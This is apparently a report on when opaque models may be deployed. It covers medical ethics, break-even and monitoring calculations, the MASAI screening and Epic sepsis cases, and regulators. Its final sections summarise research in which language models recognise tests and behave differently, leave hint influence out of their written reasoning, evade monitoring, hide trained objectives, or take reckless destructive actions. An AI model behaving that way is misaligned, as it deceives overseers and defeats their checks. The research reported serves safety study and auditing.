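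Hatherley and colleagues think the preference for interpretable models can also be justified, because better accuracy does not guarantee better health. This is a good reason to doubt claims about opaque models that no one has tried on patients, but a weaker reason to expect more from interpretable ones. In the experiments where people acted on a model's output, explanations improved performance only slightly on average, and seeing a simple model's weights made people worse at correcting its large mistakes.

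Patients and their doctors may have different preferences. Most of the jurors van der Veer and colleagues questioned chose accuracy over explanation for strokes and kidney transplants. Rueda and colleagues cite a study by Nussberger and colleagues in which people made the same choice about scarce medical treatments.

A majority cannot consent on behalf of a patient who disagrees. Blackman and Veerapen answer that informed consent does not require knowing how a treatment works, and that doctors already treat illnesses of unknown cause. But patients do need to know the benefits and risks, and unverified reliance makes the risks harder to state. A doctor can report a model's average error rate, but not how likely it is to fail for a patient in an unfamiliar setting. A patient could still accept that uncertainty if the doctor disclosed it.

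### Fair procedures and forbidden grounds

Some objections would remain however accurate the model became. Rueda and colleagues raise them about the allocation of donated livers, which are scarce. Most countries give priority to the patients most likely to die while waiting, using a score that combines three blood measurements. The United Kingdom uses 28 characteristics of the donor and recipient to predict which match would bring the most benefit. A doctor can work out how much each factor counted in either system, but nobody can do this with the neural networks that researchers have proposed.

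Rueda and colleagues distinguish fair outcomes from fair procedures. A fair outcome requires livers to go where they do the most good, and accurate predictions help with that. A procedure is fair only if people can learn the grounds for a decision, check them for bias and hold someone responsible. A patient who may die because a network ranked someone else higher has a moral claim to know why, even if the law grants no right to an explanation.

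A particular worry is that a model may rely on forbidden grounds such as race. Developers can remove ethnicity and gender from the inputs, but a network may still infer them from combinations of clinical measurements. Rueda and colleagues argue that this could happen but do not measure how often it does. Suppose patients from a poor minority lose transplanted livers more often because they struggle to pay for the drugs that prevent rejection. Inferring ethnicity would make the network's predictions more accurate, but a hospital that followed them would refuse people livers because they were poor, so improving accuracy could make the discrimination worse.

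A transplant service could find some of these problems by comparing how the network ranks patients with similar medical needs from different groups, but it could not tell from a gap alone whether there was a legitimate reason for it.

Explanations would not guarantee fairness either. Blackman and Veerapen point out that an explainable model learns from the same flawed data as an opaque one. Rueda and colleagues acknowledge that maximising benefit can systematically disadvantage old and poor patients. A fully explained model could still do this, although people would at least know what to object to.

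Blackman and Veerapen also complain that many critics equate using an opaque model with leaving the decision to a machine. If a doctor decides with the model's help, a patient can still question the doctor and appeal. This is a good answer when the doctor has reasons independent of the model. But when only the score separates two otherwise similar patients, the doctor can only cite the score to explain the choice.

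Rueda and colleagues would allow opaque models more readily when everyone will eventually receive treatment. With three livers and three compatible patients, for example, accuracy can take priority over explainability because every patient will get a liver. It is less clear whether a long waiting list meets this condition, since a patient near the bottom may die before a liver becomes available.

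### The double-standard argument

People often cannot explain their own decisions correctly. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) therefore argues that critics hold machines to a standard that no judge, doctor or loan officer meets. It quotes a researcher who thinks that much human decision-making depends on the first few seconds and on how much the decision-maker likes the applicant. A loan officer who decides this way may sincerely give a different reason afterwards. Nobody demands an account of the officer's brain activity, and it would not help the applicant.

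Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but think machines should give the kind of reasons that people give each other. They criticise a House of Lords committee that in 2018 opposed deploying any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. They warn that such a rule could keep the best methods out of the fields that would gain most from them.

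Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people ask more of algorithms than of humans because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide, as Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society. If they are right, this double standard usually comes from a mistake, but there could still be a good reason for it.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill offers such a reason. Hill argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much alike across people, whereas models are trained on many datasets, pursue different goals and change quickly, so they can go wrong in ways nobody has seen before. Hill gives no measurements, but the COVID-19 study contains an example. A tired or prejudiced radiologist might miss an infection, but would not diagnose one from the style of the letter on the film.

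How errors are shared matters too. People tend to make familiar kinds of mistake, but not all about the same patients. Every hospital that uses a given model gets the same output for the same X-ray. If two opinions are each wrong with probability e, the probability that both are wrong about a yes-or-no diagnosis is

e² + r × e(1 − e),

where r is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With e = 0.1, the results are:

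| Source of the two opinions | r | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two doctors whose errors are independent | 0 | 1% |
| Two doctors with some shared habits | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| The same model at two hospitals | 1 | 10% |

A second opinion from the same model is no check on the first. Likewise, an applicant whom one bank has wrongly refused gains nothing by applying to another bank that uses the same model and data.

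How far this favours people depends on how independently they judge. Doctors share textbooks, teachers and prejudices, and surgeons kept performing the old breast operations because they shared a theory. Two different models can also share a shortcut if they were trained on the same records.

Shared errors also have an advantage, because a fault that affects 100 hospitals leaves many similar mistakes to find, and developers can correct it everywhere with one update. Prejudice is harder to correct because, as Zerilli and colleagues note, evidence often fails to change a prejudiced person's mind. But a model with unverified reliance may repeat the same fault at every hospital until somebody notices the pattern in its mistakes and traces it to a cause.

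### Questions of fact and questions of value

Better evidence could settle several of these disputes, at least for a particular model and use.

| Question of fact | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Is the opaque model more accurate than the best available interpretable one? | Develop both with equal care and test them on the same patients |
| Will it stay accurate where people intend to use it? | Test it there, including on cases where suspected shortcuts would fail |
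| Do patients do better when doctors have it? | Run a trial that measures their health |
| Does ethnicity influence its rankings through other inputs? | Check whether the inputs reveal ethnicity, then test how those inputs affect the rankings |
| Does it repeat errors more than people do? | Compare which patients the model and several doctors get wrong |

Even if every empirical question were settled, and an opaque network made donated livers last six months longer on average than a readable score did, people could still disagree about whether that gain justifies ranking patients without being able to tell them why. They could also disagree about whether a proxy for ethnicity may count when it improves predictions, and whether a patient may insist on a doctor's unaided judgment. Rueda and colleagues want both accuracy and fair procedures, but do not say how much of one to give up for the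 other.

London worries most about withholding a model that would have saved lives, and Rudin about deploying one with a hidden fault when a readable model would have done as well. Evidence can show how likely each mistake is, but to assign the burden of proof, people also have to decide how much worse one mistake would be than the other.

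## Deciding whether to deploy

If an opaque model's reliance stays unverified after testing, a hospital can decide what to do in six steps:

1. Fix the task and the population. Write down what the output will change, for which patients and with which equipment.
2. Name the best available alternative, such as an interpretable model or current practice.
3. Estimate how likely a hidden shortcut is to fail, and how much harm the failure would do.
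4. Run a prospective trial, which applies the model to new patients and follows what happens to them.
5. Restrict use to the conditions that the trial covered.
6. Monitor the model in use, with a written rule for withdrawing it.

These steps largely follow London's conditions for accepting an opaque model and add an estimate of what the hospital could lose if the model has a hidden fault.

The alternative in step 2 has to be serious, because almost any model looks good next to a weak one. For example, if two radiologists normally read each scan, the model should be compared with two radiologists.

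Old records cannot replace the trial in step 4, because staff created them before anyone could react to the model's output. A hospital can begin with a silent phase, in which the model runs on new patients but nobody sees the results. This measures accuracy on current patients without affecting their care. A randomised trial can then show whether patients do better when doctors see the output.

A shortcut that works throughout the trial will still go unnoticed, so the hospital needs step 5. If the trial used two types of scanner, the hospital can block the model from reading images from a third type. It can only do this for conditions that somebody has recorded, so it also needs step 6.

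### A break-even calculation

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people a year for a disease that 200 of them have. An interpretable model finds 80% of the cases and misses 40. An opaque model finds 88% and misses 24, but it may rely on a shortcut. If the shortcut fails at this clinic, the model finds only 60% of the cases and misses 80. The false-positive rate is the same for both models, whether or not the shortcut fails, so the clinic only has to compare the number of missed cases.

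If q is the probability that the shortcut fails, the expected number of misses with the opaque model is

(1 − q) × 24 + q × 80 = 24 + 56q.

This is lower than 40 if q is below 16/56, or about 0.29. Even if the clinic thinks the chance of failure is one in four, the opaque model has fewer expected misses, 38 against 40.

Monitoring makes the opaque model more attractive. Suppose the shortcut fails from the first day, and the clinic notices after a fraction t of the year and returns to the interpretable model. It then misses 80t + 40(1 − t) cases, and the opaque model is the better choice if

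q < 16 / (16 + 40t).

| When the clinic notices the failure | Misses if the shortcut fails | Opaque model better if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80 | 0.29 |
| After half the year | 60 | 0.44 |
| After a quarter of the year | 50 | 0.62 |
| After a tenth of the year | 44 | 0.80 |

The threshold also depends on how badly the model fails. If the model found only 40% of cases without its shortcut, it would miss 120 cases, and with no monitoring the threshold would fall from 0.29 to 0.17. If the opaque model also raised more false alarms, the clinic would first have to decide how many needless follow-up tests are as bad as one missed case.

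Deploying the model can also be a gamble even when the average result is favorable. With q at one in four and no monitoring, the clinic will probably prevent 16 missed diagnoses, but it may instead add 40. A clinic that especially wants to avoid the worse outcome could reasonably set a lower maximum for q than the formula gives.

### Why the probability of failure is hard to estimate

Test results give no value for q, because it concerns conditions that the tests left out. One way to get a rough limit is to count hospitals. If the shortcut has held at n hospitals chosen at random from those that might use the model, the upper 95% confidence limit for q is

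1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is 0.45 for five hospitals and 0.28 for nine. The clinic would therefore need nine successful hospitals and no failures to be reasonably confident that q is below 0.29. If it can notice a failure within a quarter of the year, the threshold rises to 0.62 and four hospitals are enough. Better monitoring can therefore partly replace evidence collected in advance.

In practice, nobody chooses the hospitals at random. Those that share data with researchers are often large teaching hospitals with similar equipment. Nine hospitals that use the same scanner may provide little more evidence than one. Even at a hospital where the shortcut has worked, it may fail after the hospital buys a new scanner.

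Knowing how the training data was collected can help in estimating q. If the images of sick and healthy patients came from separate collections, as in the COVID-19 study, a shortcut is likely and q should be high. If one clinic took all the images in the same way, before anyone knew the diagnoses, there is less reason to expect one. People who know the data can give a range for q more honestly than a single number. If the whole range is below the threshold, the clinic does not need a more exact estimate. If the threshold falls within the range, the clinic can look for a faster way to notice failures, test the model at more hospitals, or keep the interpretable model.

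### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

A screening clinic learns about missed cases slowly. Someone wrongly given the all-clear may return with symptoms a year or two later, or go to another hospital. The clinic confirms the cases it has found much sooner, because everyone with a positive result gets a follow-up test.

In the example, the first 2,500 people should produce about 44 confirmed cases if the opaque model is working and about 30 if its shortcut has failed. The clinic could decide in advance to withdraw the model if there are 36 or fewer confirmed cases. Because the counts vary by chance, this rule would miss about 12% of failures and wrongly withdraw a working model about 13% of the time. Even with these mistakes, the rule lowers the threshold for q to about 0.52, compared with 0.62 without a rule.

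The rule assumes that 2% of the people screened have the disease. If only 1.4% do, a working model will yield about 31 confirmed cases, and the clinic will withdraw it unnecessarily. If 2.9% do, a model whose shortcut has failed will yield about 44, and the clinic will not notice the failure.

To tell these situations apart, the clinic can run the interpretable model on the same people. A change in how common the disease is should affect both models' counts, while a failed shortcut should affect only one. But the clinic then has to follow up everyone either model flags, which means more tests. Giving follow-up tests to a random sample of people with negative results is more direct but expensive. About 1 in 400 of them would have the disease if the opaque model were working and about 1 in 120 if it had failed, so 500 tests would find about one case if the model were working and about four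 if it had failed.

Acting on a model's output can also distort the evidence of its accuracy. If a warning leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the records may show a false alarm, so effective treatment can make the model look less accurate.

Some outcomes are never observed. A lender sees when a borrower it approved fails to pay, but not whether an applicant it refused would have paid. To find out, it could approve a small random share of the applicants the model rejects. A lender may accept the resulting bad loans, but a hospital could not send seriously ill patients home for the same purpose.

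If nobody can detect the failure, the threshold stays at 0.29 however long the clinic uses the model. With monitoring, the threshold rises the longer the model is in use. A failure that the clinic catches after three months lasts for only a twelfth of a three-year period, so the threshold for that period is about 0.83.

The withdrawal rule should name the measure, the limit, the dates of the checks and the person who can switch the model off. It works only if the alternative is ready, so the clinic has to keep the interpretable model installed and its staff trained to use it. The clinic should write the rule before launch, because people who have invested in a model can easily find reasons to wait for more data.

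### A screening system that passed and a sepsis alarm that did not

An opaque system did well in MASAI, a prospective trial of breast screening in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with Transpara, a commercial system based on neural networks. Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the others.

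As a safety limit, the researchers required in advance that screening with the system find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023 that, among the first 80,000 women, it found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the standard group. The results for the whole trial, which Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, were similar.

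| | With Transpara | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists also made 44% fewer readings in the group with Transpara.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better test of screening is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative result and before the next screening. Gommers and colleagues reported these in *The Lancet* in January 2026, about three years after the last women joined the trial. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with Transpara and 1.76 without it. These results were enough to conclude that the new procedure was not meaningfully worse by that measure, but not that it was better.

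The trial measured what happened to the women, not which features of the images the system relied on. A radiologist also read every mammogram, so the results do not support using the system alone. The early results came from a single Swedish screening centre with one make of mammography machine, so a clinic with different machines would need its own evidence.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a less encouraging example. Epic, whose software manages patient records at many American hospitals, supplied the model to warn of sepsis before staff noticed it. The model was a form of logistic regression, but Epic kept much of the detail private, so hospitals could not examine it as they could a published model.

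In April 2020, a committee responsible for clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospital used its authority to turn off the model and its alerts. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and the model was producing spurious alerts. Fever had become a much poorer sign of bacterial sepsis because so many patients had COVID-19.

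The model had problems before the pandemic too. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong, Otles and colleagues compared its outputs with diagnoses for 38,455 earlier hospital stays at Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it would have raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Epic objected that the study had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model.

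In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic now advised hospitals to train its sepsis model on their own data, and had revised the model to rely less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Such an order predicts a sepsis diagnosis well, but it is of little use in an early warning because the doctor already suspects an infection.

A later study of the Epic model, by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2024, measured how much this kind of information matters. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers used outputs from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they used only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53, which is close to guessing, when they also excluded outputs from after a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent performance came from identifying patients whom doctors were already investigating.

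Defining the task in step 1 would have exposed this problem. An early-warning model has to work before doctors become suspicious, so a test that includes later outputs does not measure how well it performs in its intended use. A silent phase that counted only warnings issued before the first blood culture or antibiotic order could have revealed the weakness, even if nobody knew how the model weighed its inputs.

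### Reasons to refuse a more accurate model

A clinic or lender sometimes has good reason to refuse an opaque model even if it expects the model to make fewer errors. One such case is when nobody will be able to see the failures. The threshold then depends entirely on q, the number people know least about, and nobody will find out if their guess is wrong. Unless the organisation can observe at least a sample of outcomes, an alternative whose faults it already knows is safer.

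Another case is when the model may rely on forbidden grounds. Suppose that 20 of the 200 people with the disease belong to an ethnic minority. The opaque model misses 14 of those 20 and 10 of the other 180, while the interpretable model misses 4 of the 20 and 36 of the 180. The opaque model misses fewer people in total, 24 rather than 40, but it misses far more of the minority. The clinic can discover this gap by comparing the groups, although a gap does not prove that the model inferred ethnicity. In American credit law, a lender may not refuse people because of their race, even if doing so would make its forecasts more accurate. If there is evidence that a lender's model does this, the lender therefore cannot defend it by showing that it is more accurate.

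The same lender must give the main reasons for each refusal. It cannot do this if it cannot establish which inputs led to the result, even if few of its loans go unpaid. An opaque model may still be acceptable if intervention tests reveal the reasons, but the lender cannot use one if the reasons remain unknown after those tests.

Finally, other people may gain from making the shortcut fail. Suppose an insurer's fraud detector relies on the layout of genuine invoices. A fraudster can submit small claims with different layouts, see which ones the insurer pays, and use those layouts for larger claims. The shortcut may have worked on every past invoice, but q is now close to 1 because somebody is looking for the weakness. People can learn to deceive an interpretable model too, but its owner knows which inputs to check. This danger is much smaller in cancer screening, because patients have no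 reason to disguise a tumour.

### How regulators match evidence to use

In the main American and European guidance for medicine, banking and aviation, the amount of explanation required varies by model. Regulators ask for more evidence when a wrong output could do more harm, though they measure potential harm in different ways.

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft framework, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), has seven steps for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it, assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The framework does not cover drug discovery or office work that has no effect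 on patients, drug quality or the reliability of studies.

The FDA assesses risk from two factors. *Model influence* is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence, and *decision consequence* is how serious a wrong decision would be. In one example, which resembles the pneumonia project, a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. Both influence and consequence are high, so the company needs strong evidence that the model is right. In another example, a model checks how much of an injectable drug is in each vial. A wrong amount could harm a patient, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of the vials independently, so the model has less influence.

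If the evidence for a model falls short, a company can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, test the model more thoroughly, introduce further controls, change the model or give up that use. Adding other evidence helps with unverified reliance because it limits the harm from a hidden shortcut even if nobody finds the shortcut. The added evidence must be independent, which rules out a second model trained on the same records.

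In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published joint transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators ask manufacturers to tell users about a device's intended use, development, performance and limits, and to explain its logic "when available". The manufacturer of an opaque device can therefore follow the principles if it discloses the rest. A clinic could use this information in steps 1 and 5 by comparing its own patients and equipment with those in the manufacturer's tests.

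American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models in April 2026. The new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, from the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, bases the amount of checking on a model's *materiality*. This combines the model's *exposure*, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects, with its *purpose*, such as meeting a regulatory requirement. A bank may only need to identify and monitor a minor model, while an important one calls for much more rigorous oversight. A model's complexity adds to its risk.

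Banks do not have to explain every model in theoretical terms. Where a theoretical review is impractical, the Federal Reserve suggests interpretability measures or comparisons with other models. It generally expects banks to validate a model before using it, but accepts that an urgent business need may make this impossible. In that case, it recommends that banks tell the people concerned what the model's limitations are and add controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. It also recommends that banks check the models they buy, even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret. The hospitals that used Epic's model were in much the same position as banks that buy such models.

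The guidance has a gap when a model's errors harm people other than the bank, because the agencies define model risk as the danger of adverse financial consequences. Wrongly refusing a creditworthy applicant may cost a large bank very little, so the strongest reasons to look for such errors come from credit law. The guidance is also not enforceable, though regulators can act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. When the new guidance came out, *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, withdrew the office's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The bulletin also announced a planned request for information about banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the new guidance leaves out.

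Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that aviation inspectors cannot rely on checking a learned model's instructions, as they would with ordinary software, because the model's behaviour comes mainly from data.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts in its March 2024 concept paper that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet all the agency's aims for explanation and for checking the learning process. It then asks them to judge whether the remaining risk calls for extra protection, such as monitoring the model's output in real time and switching to a conventional backup system if something goes wrong, or letting the user turn the model off. The need for such protection grows with the model's autonomy and with how critical its function is, but the protection cannot make up for an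 inadequate safety assessment.

For models trained on labelled examples, EASA will initially not accept machine learning in aircraft components at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, which apply to the most safety-critical functions. It plans to review this restriction as it gains experience.

In a conference paper, EASA (2026) applies a similar principle to the AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs, but if they rely on an output in safety-related work without checking it, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This is close to the FDA's idea of model influence.

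| Guidance | What determines the amount of evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, drugs | Model influence and decision consequence | Non-binding draft from January 2025, still listed as a draft in FDA guidance records in July 2026 |
| FDA and partners, devices | The risks, the users and what they need to know | Non-binding principles from June 2024 |
| Federal Reserve and partners, banks | Exposure and purpose, together with the model's own risk | Non-binding guidance in use since April 2026, mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets |
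| EASA, aviation | How critical the function is and how much authority the AI has | Preparatory guidance from March 2024, with binding rules still in preparation |

EASA's documents are still changing. The agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and a second proposal is meant to connect them to existing aviation rules, as Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports. In June 2026, EASA released a new version of the concept paper that also covers systems with more autonomy, and took comments on it until 12 August.

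If a real-time backup detects a wrong output within seconds, t in the break-even calculation is almost zero, and the operator can tolerate a high probability that the shortcut will fail. This works for a model that predicts how fast an aircraft will climb, because instruments soon show the actual rate. It works much less well for a model that reads mammograms, because no instrument can immediately show that the model has missed a cancer. A second radiologist can catch some of the misses, but the clinic can't learn how many remain until the interval cancers appear.

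## Language models whose use is not fixed in advance

A company that releases a general-purpose language model does not know what the model will be used for or what its inputs will look like, so it cannot begin by fixing the task and the population, as a clinic testing a screening model does. One user asks for a wedding speech, another asks about chest pain, and another connects the model to a payroll system. Each of these is a different intended use with different harms.

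Open text also makes the inputs hard to test. An auditor can go through the 46 findings in a pneumonia record one at a time. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible requests of only 20 tokens. Nearly all are nonsense, but testers can still try only a tiny fraction of the sensible ones. A model may also answer two wordings of the same request differently.

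Testing is harder still when the model works as an *agent*, which means that software carries out the commands the model writes, such as opening a file or sending an email, and returns the results as new input. The agent's input at the tenth step depends on its actions in the first nine. Records from an old model are of little use for testing a new one, because once the new model takes an action that the old one didn't, the records no longer show what would have happened next. Testers have to build a simulated computer system and let the model act in it.

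### Whether a model recognises a test

A simulation is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured whether 12 language models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, the latter mostly from public collections of chats and coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

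The AUC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the highest AUC among that company's models. Some of this may reflect writing style, since every model rated transcripts written by one Claude model as the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real use.

The researchers asked directly, so they measured an ability. A model may not think about tests unprompted, or may notice one and carry on as usual. If it does act on what it notices, the damage to the evidence can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate m, but only when it doesn't think it is in a test. If it takes a share r of tests and a share f of real conversations for tests, then

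rate in tests = (1 − r) × m, and rate in real use = (1 − f) × m.

With m at 1%, r at 0.8 and f at 0.2, testers see misbehaviour in 0.2% of cases and users in 0.8%. If r is 1, no number of tests will reveal the misbehaviour.

Researchers disagree about how often models act this way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing written thoughts about tests changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which this had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment in which it suppressed the internal signals that its model associates with tests. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful requests, while most other results changed little. Anthropic noted that suspecting a test may be part of how the model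 spots misuse, in which case that suspicion would also help in real use.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Because these steps come first, they can be part of how the model reaches its answer, but the model also computes a great deal that it never writes down. Somebody therefore has to check whether the steps are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer, before treating them as the explanation that other opaque models lack.

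Anthropic ran such a check in 2025. Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the design and repeats it on other models:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

There were six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert or a visual pattern marking the right option. Others would worry an overseer, such as an improperly obtained answer or a hint that revealed how a grading program worked. Because the hint had changed the answer, reasoning that didn't mention it left out a cause of that answer.

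Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so length does not indicate that a model has disclosed the hint. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

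Young put 498 questions to 12 openly available models, once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. These figures do not prove that newer models are more likely to acknowledge a hint than the two Anthropic tested, because the rate also depends on how the text is classified. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

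It also matters whether people read a model's reasoning or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have seen no such words in about two-thirds of cases. Searching for words can overstate how often the hint's influence is disclosed, since the text can mention a professor's opinion without identifying it as the reason for the answer.

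*Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint could lead a model into an argument it would otherwise reject, or slightly bias many steps without appearing in any of them. Researchers can investigate the hint's effect by having the model regenerate the rest of its reasoning from different points and recording where the likely answer shifts.

Reasoning that leaves things out can still help an overseer. For example, a note about deleting a file is worth reading even if it omits half of the model's reasons. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that whether reasoning helps an overseer is a separate question from whether it is faithful. They asked a jury of three language models to judge another model's analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference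 answer. For the main model, its verdicts matched the human ones in 42% of cases, while calling every analysis correct would have matched them in 53%.

In their other experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint had changed, but a simple rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well, so the reasoning may have added nothing. They recommend that anyone who claims to oversee a model by reading its reasoning state which links in the argument they have tested and which they assume.

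Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. In June 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's reasoning as denser and more full of jargon than that of earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, acknowledges that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages inside ordinary text, and its tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its written reasoning.

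### Searching for a hidden objective

One alternative is to look inside the model. To test whether this works, researchers need a model with a known fault. For a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to exploit systematic errors in the *reward model*, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then searched for the hidden objective without knowing what it was.

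Marks and colleagues reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) that three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send it messages. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the associated behaviour. Access seems to have helped, but one failure is weak evidence, and the exercise can't separate the value of the weights from that of the data.

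In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared methods on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. A language model acting as an automated investigator then examined each one and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The investigator's success rate depended on the tools it had besides ordinary chat.

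| Additional tool | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer must begin with | 51.6% |
| Adjusting internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but often lowered it on models trained more strongly not to confess. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. The investigator was a fairly small model and failed to use some of the useful evidence the tools produced, so a skilled person might do better with them. A real auditor also has the harder task of working out whether there is anything to find.

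Anthropic has tested its own audits in a similar way. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported on its Alignment Science Blog that a person working with an automated auditor had identified three models trained to sabotage the company and had not flagged two harmless ones. The three sabotage models had not been trained in concealment. Identifying three out of three is also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a method that catches only 37% of such models.

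### Interpretability in release decisions

Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to report its tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) uses interpretability mainly to look for problems that the behavioural tests could miss. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, and its internal activity indicated that it represented them as transgressions at the time. The researchers also found signs that it recognised when it was being tested without writing this in its output. These findings rule out misunderstanding as the explanation for the reckless actions. Anthropic still went ahead with the release and judged the alignment risk, meaning the danger from the model's own aims and conduct, to be very low.

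Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) analyzes the model's internals in a section on how reliable the assessment was. The company rated the risk as very low partly because Opus 5 showed no worrying properties that Fable 5 lacked. That is reasonable if the earlier assessment was right, but the comparison would not reveal a fault that both sets of tests missed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, points out that many of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

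In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want interpretability to reveal what test scores cannot. They argue that a claim about how a model works can count as an evaluation if it is falsifiable, other researchers can reproduce it, and it predicts what the model will do on new inputs.

The main example is a program that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, and one unit in the network makes the program choose the masculine form. The unit could represent "doctor", which would be a bias, or "male", which would be harmless. It is impossible to tell which from the training data, but testing the unit on a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job could show it.

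Lee and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders often miss shortcuts on unfamiliar data, where an auditor most needs the method to work. In one case they cite, a feature that controlled refusals in chats did not carry over to ordinary web text. They rate four common families of methods against their three standards, and none clearly meets all of them. Their argument strongly supports developing better methods, but it gives a company little reason to rely on the present ones alone.

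### How much understanding to require before release

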